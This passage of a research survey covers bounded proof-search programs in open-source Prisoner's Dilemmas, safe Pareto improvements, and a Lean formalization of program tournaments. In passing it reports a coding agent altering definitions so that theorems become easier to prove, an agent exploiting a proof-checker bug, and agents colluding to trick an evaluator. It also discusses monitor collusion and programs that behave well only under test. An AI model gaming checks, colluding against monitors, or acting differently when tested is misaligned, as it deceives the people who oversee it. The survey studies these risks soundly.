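Pudlák also obtained an upper bound by finding proofs of Con(*n*) in S whose length is at most a polynomial in *n*. Instead of checking every string, S can define truth for formulas of limited complexity and show that every line of a short enough proof is true, so no such proof ends in a contradiction. *Incompleteness in the finite domain* states the result for theories that have finitely many axioms and can code finite sequences. That statement doesn't cover PA, which has infinitely many axioms, but *Short Proofs for Slow Consistency* (2017)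 credits Pudlák with a polynomial bound for "a large class of natural theories".

For *n* = 1,000,000, a polynomial upper bound such as *n*² would allow a trillion symbols, while the lower bound is only in the thousands. Duclaux and colleagues need to know whether Con(*n*) has a proof of about *n* symbols. They call this the bounded consistency problem, and as far as they know, it is open.

### A game whose outcome depends on the open problem

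CupodTrollBot cooperates with every program except CUPOD. It defects if it finds a proof, within its budget of *k* symbols, that its counterpart's code is exactly CUPOD's, and otherwise it cooperates.

CupodTrollBot cooperates with a FairBot at every budget, because the statement CupodTrollBot tries to prove is false and so its search fails. The FairBot has the same budget *k* and needs a proof that CupodTrollBot cooperates. CupodTrollBot cooperates only because its search fails, so the FairBot must prove in at most *k* symbols that a search with a budget of *k* symbols fails.

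Finding that certificate would solve the bounded consistency problem. A contradiction implies everything, so a few more lines would turn any contradiction in S slightly shorter than *k* symbols into a proof that the FairBot's code is CUPOD's. If the FairBot proves, in about *k* symbols, that no such proof exists, it has in effect proved that S has no contradiction of nearly *k* symbols.

If the certificate fits, both programs cooperate and get 2 points each. If it doesn't, the FairBot defects and gets 3, while CupodTrollBot cooperates and gets 0. This failure is unsafe for CupodTrollBot because it cooperates by default, whereas a failure between two FairBots is safe for both. Duclaux and colleagues present both outcomes and, where they need to pick one, assume by convention that the certificate doesn't fit.

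In all their games, both programs have the same budget. If Pudlák's upper bound applies to S, both should cooperate when CupodTrollBot searches up to *k* symbols and the FairBot searches up to a large enough polynomial in *k*, because the certificate then fits within the FairBot's budget.

### PrudentBot with a limited search

Critch and colleagues asked whether PrudentBot has a version with limited searches, and Duclaux and colleagues construct one. Like the original, it checks that its counterpart cooperates with it and defects against DefectBot, but it runs both checks in S, with a limit of *k* symbols each.

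A FairBot defects against DefectBot only because its search fails, so PrudentBot again needs a certificate for a search of *k* symbols. Duclaux and colleagues work out PrudentBot's games against 14 programs, including a copy of itself. Six of the outcomes depend on whether such certificates fit. The table lists PrudentBot's action first, with C for cooperate and D for defect.

| Counterpart | Certificate doesn't fit | Certificate fits |
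|---|---|---|
| FairBot | (D, D) | (C, C) |
| CIMCIC | (D, D) | (C, C) |
| PrudentBot | (D, D) | (C, C) |
| EBot, which tests its counterpart by running it against simple programs | (D, C) | (C, C) |
| CUPOD | (D, C) | (D, D) |
| DIMDID, which defects if it proves that its own defection implies the other's | (D, C) | (D, D) |

PrudentBot defects in the other eight games whether or not the certificates fit. If they don't fit, it defects against all 14 programs, as DefectBot would. Its additional check was meant to exclude only programs that cooperate too easily, but in that case it excludes all 14.

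Duclaux and colleagues remark that programs with budgets have no stronger system to move to, only a larger budget. This is true in their framework because every program searches in S. If a program could run one check in a stronger system, the certificate would be short. PA+1 has the consistency of PA as an axiom, so it can prove that PA has no contradiction of up to *n* symbols in a few lines plus the digits of *n*.

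### Budgets for a list of proposals

Programs that test several proposals in turn also have to prove that earlier searches failed. Critch and colleagues leave a small example as an open problem, in which the Prisoner's Dilemma has a third action, "encroach". Mutual cooperation gives each player 2 points, mutual defection 1 and mutual encroachment 0, but encroaching is always the best reply. Their proposed program, CDEBot, first looks for a proof of mutual cooperation, then for a proof of mutual defection, and encroaches if both searches fail.

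CDEBot should reach mutual defection with EUPOD, a program that encroaches unless it proves that its counterpart defects. Critch and colleagues don't see how to apply the bounded Löb theorem here, because CDEBot defects only if its search for mutual cooperation fails. The theorem requires a single proof that covers all budgets, and S has no such proof that the search fails.

The following is an inference from these results, not a published theorem. At any particular budget, a certificate that CDEBot's search for mutual cooperation failed can replace the missing general proof. If EUPOD's budget is large enough to produce this certificate, the circular argument should work as it does for two FairBots, and both programs defect. Otherwise, both encroach and get 0 instead of 1.

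LaVictoire's bargaining programs would face the same requirement if they ran all their searches in S. In the earlier example, A tests (3, 2) and then (2, 2), while B tests (2, 3) and then (2, 2). To agree on (2, 2), A must certify that B's search for (2, 3) failed, and B must certify that A's search for (3, 2) failed. Each program's budget for (2, 2) must therefore be large enough to fit a certificate that the other's first search failed.

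How fast the budgets must grow depends on the bounded consistency problem. Suppose the first budget is one million symbols. If a certificate for a search of *n* symbols takes only slightly more than *n* symbols, each budget need only be slightly larger than the one before. If it takes *n*² symbols, the next three budgets must exceed 10¹², 10²⁴ and 10⁴⁸ symbols. A certificate for the longest earlier search also covers the shorter ones, so the programs don't need a separate certificate for each search.

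Unequal budgets can now prevent an agreement even if all of them are large. Suppose certificates take *n*² symbols and the programs use these budgets:

| | Budget for the first search | Budget for (2, 2) | Budget needed for (2, 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10⁶ | 10¹³ | more than 10¹⁸ |
| B | 10⁹ | 10¹⁹ | more than 10¹² |

A's budget for (2, 2) would be enough if B's first search were as short as A's, but it isn't enough to prove that B's search of 10⁹ symbols fails. A therefore finds no proof and doesn't do its part in (2, 2). By soundness, B finds no proof either. The failure is safe, but each program gets 0 instead of 2.

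The designers could avoid this by agreeing on a schedule of budgets in advance. A program could also read its counterpart's budgets from the source code and set its own later budgets to match, much as Critch's programs allow for the length of their counterpart's code. This isn't circular, because each budget depends only on the budgets for earlier searches. However, each program would need a way to identify which numbers in the other's code are budgets, and would need the lengths of the certificates.

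The programs could instead keep LaVictoire's rule of using a stronger proof system for each successive deal. A single proof in the stronger system then covers a failed search at every budget, so the budgets don't have to grow in this way. But if one program lags behind, it has to prove that a search in a system stronger than its own fails. This is possible in principle because the search is limited, but the proofs may be very long. *Short Proofs for Slow Consistency* describes Pudlák's conjecture that a theory T has no proofs of length polynomial in *n* that T plus the axiom "T is consistent" yields no contradiction within *n* symbols. If Pudlák is right, a program that searches in PA can't make up for a counterpart's use of PA+1 with a budget that grows only polynomially.

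## Renegotiating from incompatible demands

The proof-based bargainers move on to a less ambitious deal only when they can prove that the searches for better ones failed. The programs in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2025) avoid these searches. They keep their conflicting demands, work out what would happen if neither side gave way, and replace that outcome if they can agree on a better one.

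### How reasonable guesses lead to a clash

DiGiovanni and colleagues study the usual open-source game, which they call a program game, but don't assume that the designers reach a program equilibrium. They use a subjective equilibrium instead, in which each designer's program is a best reply to what that designer believes the other will submit, and these beliefs may be wrong.

In their example, two programs schedule a meeting. Meeting in slot 1 gives payoffs of (3, 1), slot 2 gives (1, 3) and slot 3 gives (1, 1). If the programs choose different slots, both players get 0. Suppose the first designer expects the other program to choose slot 2 unless it meets a program whose code is "always slot 1", in which case it switches to slot 1. The first designer's best reply is then to submit "always slot 1". If the second designer has the mirror-image belief and submits "always slot 2", the meeting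 never takes place, because although the programs can read each other's code, neither contains an instruction to switch slots.

### The renegotiation rule

A renegotiation program has two parts. One is an original program, which contains the designer's demand. The other is a renegotiation function, which assigns to each outcome either the same outcome or one that is at least as good for both players. The program then works as follows:

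1. It checks whether the counterpart's code has the same two-part form. If not, it runs its original program against the counterpart.
2. If the form matches, it calculates the outcome that the two original programs would produce against each other.
3. It applies both renegotiation functions to that outcome.
4. If both functions return the same result, it does its part in the new outcome. Otherwise, it does its part in the original one.

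In the scheduling game, both functions could replace every mismatch with slot 3, so the players would get (1, 1) instead of (0, 0).

Each program's action depends on the other's code, but neither program runs the other in full. Step 1 only compares the other's code with a template, and step 2 runs only the original programs, which aren't renegotiation programs themselves. DiGiovanni and colleagues assume that the original programs halt when run against each other, so the whole calculation also halts, and it doesn't need proof search or Löb's theorem.

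The template makes this test more flexible than copy-matching, because the designers can fill in the two parts differently. But unlike FairBot's test, it can still miss a program that renegotiates the same way if it is written in a different form.

### Safe Pareto improvements and the choice between them

Attaching the same renegotiation function to both programs is an example of a safe Pareto improvement, an idea that Caspar Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer introduced in 2022. Let *p* be the pair of original programs, *f*(*p*) the changed pair, and *U*ᵢ the payoff of player *i*. The change *f* is a safe Pareto improvement if *U*ᵢ(*f*(*p*)) ≥ *U*ᵢ(*p*) for both players and every pair *p*, and at least one player does strictly better for some pair. For example, two countries about to fight over a territory could instead hold a lottery that gives each country the same chance of winning the territory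 as the war would have.

The word "safe" means that the players don't have to agree on what would otherwise have happened. *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2026) illustrates why this matters with the game of Chicken, in which each player wants the other to swerve. If both expect the other to swerve, neither regards a fair coin toss to decide who swerves as an improvement, even if they could make a binding agreement to use one.

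But the players still have to choose the same improvement. One country may accept only the lottery based on the chances of winning the war, while the other accepts only a 50–50 lottery. Similarly, in the bargaining problem with best deals (2, 3) and (3, 2), A's function might replace (0, 0) with (3, 2) and B's might replace it with (2, 3). The functions' results differ at step 4, so both programs get 0. Oesterheld and Conitzer call this the SPI selection problem.

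### Offering sets of outcomes

DiGiovanni and colleagues partly solve this problem by letting each program offer a *set* of outcomes. Each program finds the outcomes common to both sets, and a shared selection function picks one that no other common outcome Pareto-dominates. If the sets have no outcomes in common, the original outcome stands.

A fixed set can lower A's payoff, though. Suppose A offers only (2.25, 1.5), and its designer considers adding (2, 2). If the counterpart accepts (2, 2) but not (2.25, 1.5), the addition raises A's payoff from 0 to 2. If the counterpart accepts both, the selection function might pick (2, 2), which would lower A's payoff from 2.25 to 2. A's set therefore has to depend on the counterpart's rule, so that A adds (2, 2) only when it helps.

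With conditional sets, each rule takes the other as an input, which could create an endless loop. DiGiovanni and colleagues assume that the programs halt here too. The change they recommend to designers doesn't create a new loop. A's new rule depends on what A's *old* program would have achieved against B. If B's designer has made the same change, this depends only on the outcome of the two old programs.

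### The Pareto meet minimum

The recommended change guarantees each player the worst payoff that it gets in any efficient outcome. The pair of these payoffs is the Pareto meet minimum (PMM):

*u*ᵢᴾᴹᴹ = the minimum of *u*ᵢ(*a*) over all efficient outcomes *a*

In the bargaining problem, the efficient outcomes lie on the edge from (2, 3) to (3, 2). The lowest payoff on this edge is 2 for both A and B, so the PMM is (2, 2).

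To secure it, A's designer takes the outcome the programs would otherwise reach and adds every outcome that gives A at least the larger of its original payoff and its PMM payoff, and gives B exactly the larger of its own two. DiGiovanni and colleagues call these outcomes A's Pareto meet projection. If the programs would otherwise get (0, 0), A adds the line from (2, 2) to (3, 2), and B adds the line from (2, 2) to (2, 3). The lines meet only at (2, 2), so the programs settle there.

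A's designer can't lose by adding the line, as long as B doesn't respond by becoming less accommodating. If B accepts none of the new outcomes, nothing changes, and if B accepts some, the result is at least as good for both players as before. The second case requires a "transitive" selection function, which never makes anyone worse off when the only outcomes added to the common set are at least as good for everyone as the previous choice.

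The main theorem applies to any subjective equilibrium in which some player gets less than its PMM payoff. If both designers extend their programs in this way, the new programs also form a subjective equilibrium with the same beliefs, and each player gets at least its PMM payoff. The theorem also covers more than two players and assumes that the available outcomes form a continuous range, which lotteries can provide.

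The theorem shows only that the extension is at least as good as the old program. DiGiovanni and colleagues therefore assume that designers include extra outcomes when doing so doesn't make them worse off. Without this assumption, A might add only (3, 2) and B only (2, 3), which would leave them at (0, 0). But a designer who sees any chance of meeting a program that accepts (2, 2) but not (3, 2) has a reason to add the whole line.

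### Why the guarantee stops there

A's designer may not want to add (2.5, 2.5) to the outcomes A accepts, even though both players prefer it to (2, 2). Suppose B would have accepted (3, 2). If B's designer can see from A's code that A also accepts (2.5, 2.5), the designer has a reason to make B accept only that outcome, and A loses half a point. Adding the outcomes on the line from (2, 2) to (3, 2) gives B's designer no such reason, because B gets 2 at every point on it.

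Repeating the renegotiation doesn't necessarily help. DiGiovanni and colleagues consider programs that renegotiate for any fixed number of rounds, where each round starts from the result of the last and improves both payoffs. They show that some beliefs still leave the players arbitrarily close to the PMM.

For example, suppose A's designer expects B to accept (2.99, 2.01) in the last round. A then has no reason to let B have more than 2.01, so it raises its limit on B's payoff from 2 to 2.01 in tiny steps. If B's designer likewise expects A to accept (2.01, 2.99), the programs make progress in every round but finish at (2.01, 2.01), although they could have had (2.5, 2.5).

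### Comparison with the proof-based outcome

The PMM is the same (2, 2) that LaVictoire's programs reached when each favoured itself, because A's fairness rule allowed B at most 2 and A's Pareto meet projection gives B exactly 2. *Individually incentivized safe Pareto improvements in open-source bargaining* states that Yudkowsky's procedure also guarantees the PMM if everyone uses it, but that he didn't prove each player would choose to use it.

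The match is less general than this suggests. Under the flat version of Yudkowsky's rule, each program gets what the other's fairness point assigns to it. If that point is efficient, the program gets at least its PMM payoff, by the definition of the PMM. It gets exactly that payoff only if the other program's fairness point is the worst efficient outcome for it. The earlier examples show how far the two can differ, provided that the programs' list includes the deal in question:

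| Case | Outcome under the fairness rule | PMM |
|---|---|---|
| Fairness points (3, 2) and (2, 3), flat rule | (2, 2) | (2, 2) |
| Fairness points (2.5, 2.5) and (2, 3), flat rule | (2, 2.5) | (2, 2) |
| Fairness points (3, 2) and (2, 3), slope of 0.1 | about (1.89, 1.89) | (2, 2) |
| Three programs dividing 6 points, flat rule | (1.5, 1.5, 1.5) | (0, 0, 0) |

The third row shows that Yudkowsky's sloped rule can fall slightly below the PMM. In the last row, the PMM guarantees each program only 0, because for each program, some efficient division gives it 0. The same is true whenever players can divide a surplus in any way and get 0 if they fail to agree.

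The guarantee is more valuable when failure is worse than giving in completely. In the forum post's example, two nations can divide a territory worth 100 in any way, or fight a war that costs each 50. The PMM is again (0, 0), so both nations avoid the cost of the war, but neither is guaranteed any land.

### What the designers must still share

Both programs need the same template and selection function. DiGiovanni and colleagues argue that choosing the function doesn't create a new bargaining problem. If a function favours B, A can offer a narrower set and reach the same outcome as under a function that favours A. The players should therefore be indifferent between functions, much as they are between programming languages.

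This removes the conflict of interest, but the designers still have to choose the same selection function. The programs that tested protocols P and Q in opposite orders were also indifferent between them, yet got nothing. Here, two programs with different selection functions would fall back on their original demands and get 0, even if (2, 2) were the only outcome that both accepted.

The programs also need to read each other's code to verify how their counterpart *would* have responded to other programs, as DiGiovanni explains in *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda*. Otherwise, A can't tell whether B bargains harder because A is willing to renegotiate.

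Other methods require less transparency. In *Promises Made, Promises Kept*, Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2025) study promises that the players can check afterwards by observing the game, such as a promise not to take a certain action. In their 2026 paper, the players commit to actions and payments for each result of a symbolic "token game", then play it by announcing moves. In one version of Chicken, the token game moves every payoff halfway towards 5, so a crash gives each player −2 instead of −9. The incentives are otherwise the same, so the players should expect the same moves as before. However, they must still commit jointly to one token game.

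### Does renegotiation encourage higher demands?

The theorem assumes that the designers commit without first seeing each other's choices. DiGiovanni reports unpublished work suggesting that the core argument doesn't depend on this assumption, but says it needs a more precise check.

A more serious difficulty concerns the designers' beliefs about their counterparts. They must be certain that a program that doesn't renegotiate will treat a renegotiation program just like the original program inside it, and that a counterpart won't respond to the added line by withdrawing other offers. DiGiovanni and colleagues consider these assumptions mild because such a punishment would gain the counterpart nothing.

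In a later agenda, DiGiovanni writes that the version with conditional sets "should be reworked" because it offers a fallback outcome unconditionally and so invites exploitation. For example, suppose B can settle for 2.5 points or demand 3, and A gives in with probability *q*. If a clash gives B nothing, B does better on average by demanding 3 only if 3*q* > 2.5, so *q* must exceed 5/6. If renegotiation gives each player 2 after a clash, B does better by demanding 3 if 3*q* + 2(1 − *q*) > 2.5, so *q* need only exceed 1/2.

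If both designers respond to this incentive, they may end up at (2, 2) when they would otherwise have settled on (2.5, 2.5). The improvement is safe for any given pair of original programs, but the prospect of renegotiation can change which original programs the designers write.

As a remedy, DiGiovanni proposes offering the fallback only to counterparts that make the same demands as they would if the other side refused to renegotiate, a condition DiGiovanni calls participation independence. A program that demands more from renegotiators then loses the fallback.

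But B can satisfy the condition by demanding 3 from everyone, even if its designer chose that demand only because most counterparts were likely to renegotiate. A stricter condition, foreknowledge independence, requires B to make the same demands it would have made if it had known in advance that its counterpart would refuse to renegotiate. The agenda leaves open whether this condition is necessary. Foreknowledge independence would be harder to check, because B's code shows how B responds to different programs but not what its designer would have written with different expectations.

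## Machine-checked outcomes and a tournament of proof-based programs

People can easily misjudge what two proof-searching programs will do. Most of the computer scientists whom Critch and colleagues polled were wrong about FairBot's game against its copy, and Critch and colleagues were also wrong about DIMCID. Running the programs isn't a practical way to find out, because searching every string up to a useful length would take far too long. Duclaux and colleagues instead wrote proofs about the programs' behaviour and had a computer check them.

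They studied twelve programs, which form 78 pairings, counting each program against its own copy. They determined the outcome of 69. For the other nine, they proved how the outcome depends on whether there is a short enough proof that a search fails, which is the bounded consistency problem again. All nine involve CIMCIC or DupocBot, their name for a FairBot with a search budget.

### What the computer checks

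The project's 159,000 lines of Lean contain about 11,000 theorems and lemmas and took about two months to write. AI agents using Anthropic's Claude models wrote most of them. Lean's kernel, the part that checks finished proofs, verified every step, so readers don't have to trust the agents.

However, the kernel doesn't check whether a theorem means what its author intended. If the definition of proof length is wrong, a correct proof about proof length is useless. This is a real risk when AI systems write the code. In the Manifund project proposal *formalizing mathematical ai safety research in lean*, the applicant reports that the coding agent Claude Code occasionally changed definitions to make a theorem easier to prove. Duclaux and colleagues designed their definitions themselves. Their results depend on ten definitions that a reader can inspect, an existing library of mathematical logic,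 and Lean's three standard axioms.

The kernel can also contain errors. *Safety Is Π₁, Provability Is Σ₁* (2026) reports that Lean's developers fixed one soundness bug in version 4.32.1 and three more in version 4.34.0. An OpenAI agent had used one of them to derive a contradiction in two ways. One safeguard is to run a second, independent checker on the same proofs.

Proofs that only people have checked can have gaps too. Levine reports that in July 2026, OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Sol found a gap in Critch's published proof of the bounded Löb theorem, and that Critch then corrected the theorem's hypothesis. As Levine describes it, the corrected hypothesis seems to require that the proof system itself can prove that the length limit *f*(*k*) grows fast enough. PA can prove this for simple functions such as *f*(*k*) = *k*, so the correction shouldn't affect the two FairBots. In any case, Duclaux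 and colleagues have used Lean to prove the version of the theorem they need.

### Exchanging the two actions

CupodBot, which Critch and colleagues call CUPOD, cooperates unless it proves that its counterpart defects. They conjectured that DupocBot defects against CupodBot while CupodBot cooperates, as happens when proof searches are unlimited, but left the proof as an open problem.

Duclaux and colleagues solved it for their proof system S by exchanging "cooperate" and "defect" throughout:

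1. Take any proof in S and exchange the symbols for the two actions. The result is another proof of the same length. The logical rules treat both symbols alike, and PA's axioms mention neither. The only other axiom says that one symbol stands for 0 and the other for 1, without saying which.
2. Exchange the two actions in DupocBot's code, including in the statement it searches for. The result is CupodBot. The same exchange turns CupodBot into DupocBot.
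3. By step 1, a program's search succeeds exactly when the corresponding search by the exchanged program succeeds. So if we exchange the actions in the code of both players, each player's action changes to the opposite one.
4. For DupocBot against CupodBot, this exchange gives the same match with the players' positions reversed. Whatever DupocBot does, CupodBot therefore does the opposite.
5. DupocBot never cooperates with a program that defects against it. So DupocBot defects and CupodBot cooperates.

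In step 3, exchanging the action symbols in a sentence must also change which program the sentence refers to. If the sentence used the program's code number, the exchange would leave that number unchanged, and the sentence would still be about the original program. Duclaux and colleagues therefore give a program and its exchanged version the same code number, and use the order of the two action symbols to indicate which one a sentence refers to.

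The result holds at every budget because the argument doesn't depend on the length of any particular proof. Both designs cooperate with programs that always cooperate, and they differ only in what they do without a proof, but when they play each other, CupodBot's designer gets the worst possible payoff. CIMCIC and DIMDID are also versions of each other with cooperation and defection swapped, and their match has the same outcome: CIMCIC defects and DIMDID cooperates.

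The argument requires equal budgets. If CupodBot's budget were exponentially larger than DupocBot's, both programs would probably defect. This is an inference from Pudlák's lower bound. DupocBot couldn't prove that CupodBot's much longer search fails, so it would still defect. CupodBot could check every string that DupocBot had examined, prove that DupocBot defects, and defect too.

### A tournament of eight programs

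Duclaux and colleagues next asked which programs designers would choose. Their tournament includes CooperateBot, DefectBot, DupocBot, CupodBot and four programs that run their counterparts' code:

- **TitForTatBot** runs its counterpart against CooperateBot and copies the result.
- **DBot** runs its counterpart against DefectBot and does the opposite.
- **OBot** cooperates only if its counterpart cooperates with both CooperateBot and DefectBot.
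- **EBot** defects against programs that cooperate with DefectBot. It cooperates with any other program that cooperates with CooperateBot or with MirrorBot, which copies what its counterpart does against it.

The payoffs differ slightly from those used earlier. Mutual cooperation gives each designer 2 and mutual defection gives each 0. If only one program defects, its designer gets 3 and the other gets −1. The table shows what the designer of each row's program earns for large budgets.

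| | Coop. | Defect | TitForTat | DBot | OBot | EBot | Dupoc | Cupod |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **CooperateBot** | 2 | −1 | 2 | −1 | 2 | −1 | 2 | 2 |
| **DefectBot** | 3 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **TitForTatBot** | 2 | 0 | 2 | 3 | −1 | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| **DBot** | 3 | −1 | −1 | 0 | −1 | −1 | −1* | 2 |
| **OBot** | 2 | 0 | 3 | 3 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| **EBot** | 3 | 0 | −1 | 3 | −1 | 2 | −1* | 2 |
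| **DupocBot** | 2 | 0 | 2 | 3* | 0 | 3* | 2 | 3 |
| **CupodBot** | 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 2 | −1 | 0 |

For the two pairings marked with asterisks, Duclaux and colleagues assume that DupocBot can't fit the proof it needs into its budget. If it can, both programs cooperate.

Designers may also choose among the programs at random. The resulting game has infinitely many equilibria, but 21 "extreme" ones determine all the others. They fall into three groups:

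| Extreme equilibria | Chance of mutual cooperation | Average payoff | Programs used |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 100% | 2 | DupocBot, alone or with CooperateBot, TitForTatBot or both |
| 1 | 11/18 | 1.5 | CooperateBot, OBot and EBot |
| 4 | 0% | 0 | DefectBot, alone or with OBot |

In every fully cooperative equilibrium, each designer chooses DupocBot with a probability of at least 1/9. Otherwise, the other designer could gain by exploiting CooperateBot or TitForTatBot. Suppose one designer chooses CooperateBot with probability *c*, TitForTatBot with probability *t* and DupocBot with probability *d*. In equilibrium, the other designer can't earn more than 2 with any program. DefectBot would earn 3*c*, so *c* is at most 2/3. OBot would earn 2*c* + 3*t*, so *t* is at most (2 − 2*c*)/3. Therefore *d* is at least (1 − *c*)/3, which is at least 1/9.

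Duclaux and colleagues also simulated populations in which programs meet at random and a program's share grows when it earns more than average. All 1,000 populations, each with a random initial mix, reached full cooperation. DupocBot survived in all of them and CupodBot in none. In 955 populations, DupocBot coexisted with both CooperateBot and TitForTatBot.

They repeated the simulations with other sets of programs, and with the opposite assumption about the conditional pairings:

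| Programs | Populations that reached full cooperation |
|---|---|
| The eight programs | 100% |
| Without CupodBot | 100% |
| With CupodTrollBot and DupocTrollBot added | 97.5% |
| With CIMCIC and DIMDID added as well | 100% |
| The eight programs, if DupocBot's proofs fit | 95.9% |

DupocTrollBot cooperates with every program except DupocBot, so DefectBot gets 3 points against it and DupocBot gets 0. When DupocBot is rare among DefectBots and OBots, it scores only when it meets another DupocBot, so it spreads very slowly. In 23 of these populations, every program was still defecting when the simulation ended. DupocTrollBot doesn't target CIMCIC, and after Duclaux and colleagues added CIMCIC, it survived alongside DupocBot in every population.

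None of these sets includes PrudentBot, which could change the result. If the proofs PrudentBot needs fit within its budget, it earns 3 against CooperateBot and 2 against DupocBot. It would then earn more than the average in any mix of those two programs.

All the programs use the same proof system and budget, so the tournament provides no evidence about programs that differ in either. The Prisoner's Dilemma also has only one cooperative outcome, so the programs never have to choose between deals such as (2, 3) and (3, 2). Their success therefore doesn't show that they could bargain.

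### When programs see only evidence about each other

Programs often can't read each other's exact code. For example, an AI system may be able to query another system without seeing its internal workings. Duclaux and colleagues model this by giving each program a probability for each of the eight programs its counterpart might be. Programs that resemble the actual counterpart get higher probabilities. One version of the experiment measures resemblance by counting the opponents against which two programs act differently. The other counts the edits needed to turn one program's code into the other's, relative to the length of the code.

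The transparency level is the share of the uncertainty about the counterpart's identity that this evidence removes. With eight equally likely programs, the uncertainty starts at three bits, so a level of 0.5 leaves 1.5 bits on average. Each program works out what it would do against each possible counterpart, then adds up the probabilities of the ones it would cooperate with. It cooperates if the total reaches a threshold, called its caution.

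Under these rules, DupocBot's analogue can now be exploited. Suppose its caution is 0.8, and the evidence gives a combined probability of 85% to programs that the analogue can prove would cooperate and 15% to DefectBot. The analogue cooperates, and its designer gets −1 if the counterpart is DefectBot. In that case its proofs are correct but concern programs other than the one it faces. The proofs also show only what each program would do if it knew for certain whom it was facing, but the actual counterpart has only probabilities too.

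The table shows the lowest transparency level at which full cooperation is an equilibrium:

| Caution | Evidence about behaviour | Evidence about code |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.14 | 0.07 |
| 0.6 | 0.29 | 0.20 |
| 0.7 | 0.44 | 0.37 |
| 0.8 | 0.48 | 0.57 |
| 0.9 | 0.66 | 0.79 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |

At or above these levels, every simulated population reached full cooperation, even though mutual defection was still an equilibrium. Below them, the populations ended in mutual defection, except in three narrow ranges, where they cycled between programs and cooperated about 20% of the time. These sharp thresholds depend on the assumption about the conditional pairings. Under the opposite assumption, high transparency still leads to full cooperation, but cooperative equilibria also appear in some separate ranges of low transparency.

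Evidence supports cooperation only if it reveals how a program will act in the real game. Duclaux and colleagues prove that when designers can always change their program's action without changing the evidence the counterpart receives, and don't choose programs at random, the equilibrium outcomes are the same as in the ordinary game. For example, suppose each program receives only its counterpart's results on certain tests, and programs can distinguish a test from the real game. A designer can then submit a program that cooperates in every test and defects in the real game.

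### Cooperation or collusion?

Barasz and colleagues and Critch and colleagues treat mutual cooperation as desirable, but Duclaux and colleagues are more concerned that it could be collusion. Developers may rely on AI agents to monitor or challenge one another. If each agent gains by reporting the other, but both do better if neither reports than if both do, they face a Prisoner's Dilemma. Mutual cooperation then means that neither reports, which defeats the purpose of the monitoring. On this view, developers might want to keep transparency below the thresholds in the table.

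Levine regards transparency as both an opportunity and a hazard, since agents that can read each other might collude in ways that people can't detect. It can be both because the game's payoffs include only the two players. Two programs can agree on a data format without harming anyone else, but if a monitor colludes with the system it is monitoring, the people relying on the monitor lose.

Duclaux and colleagues cite reports that OpenAI agents collaborated to trick an evaluator in the 2026 Hugging Face incident, and that some agents ended their own runs to obtain information for others. They expect transparency to increase collusion among advanced language models too, but their experiments involve only simple programs, and they acknowledge a large gap between the two.

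### Other formalizations in Lean

*Proving Your Way to Cooperation* (2026), an earlier version of the project by the same group, covered nine programs and 45 pairings. The proofs were handwritten, but an automated system that turns descriptions of strategies into Lean theorems reproved 40 of the 45 outcomes without help. According to Levine, the earlier version used a specially designed proof calculus, while the later one uses PA with the two action symbols.

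Duclaux and colleagues consider Berns's *ModalAgents* (2026) the closest work by others. It formalizes the programs of Barasz and colleagues with unlimited proof searches, so it doesn't deal with proof lengths. *Mechanizing Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems and Provability Logic* describes the logic library that Duclaux and colleagues build on. That project also covers Solovay's theorem, which identifies the general laws of □ that PA can prove.

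In *Lean-Verified Handshake*, Ondras studies a mechanism that lets agents coordinate without revealing their code, provided they all agree to use it. It applies to Stag Hunt games, in which mutual cooperation is best for everyone but cooperating alone is risky. Each agent declares its intention through the mechanism, which makes the declarations binding. Declaring cooperation is then never worse than declaring defection, whatever the others declare. *Axiom-Audited Trustworthy Formalization of Game-Theoretic Commitment in Lean* contains a closely matching theorem and separately states its one trust assumption, that the declarations reflect what the agents actually intend. DupocBot doesn't need this assumption, because it reads its counterpart's code and proves what the counterpart will do.
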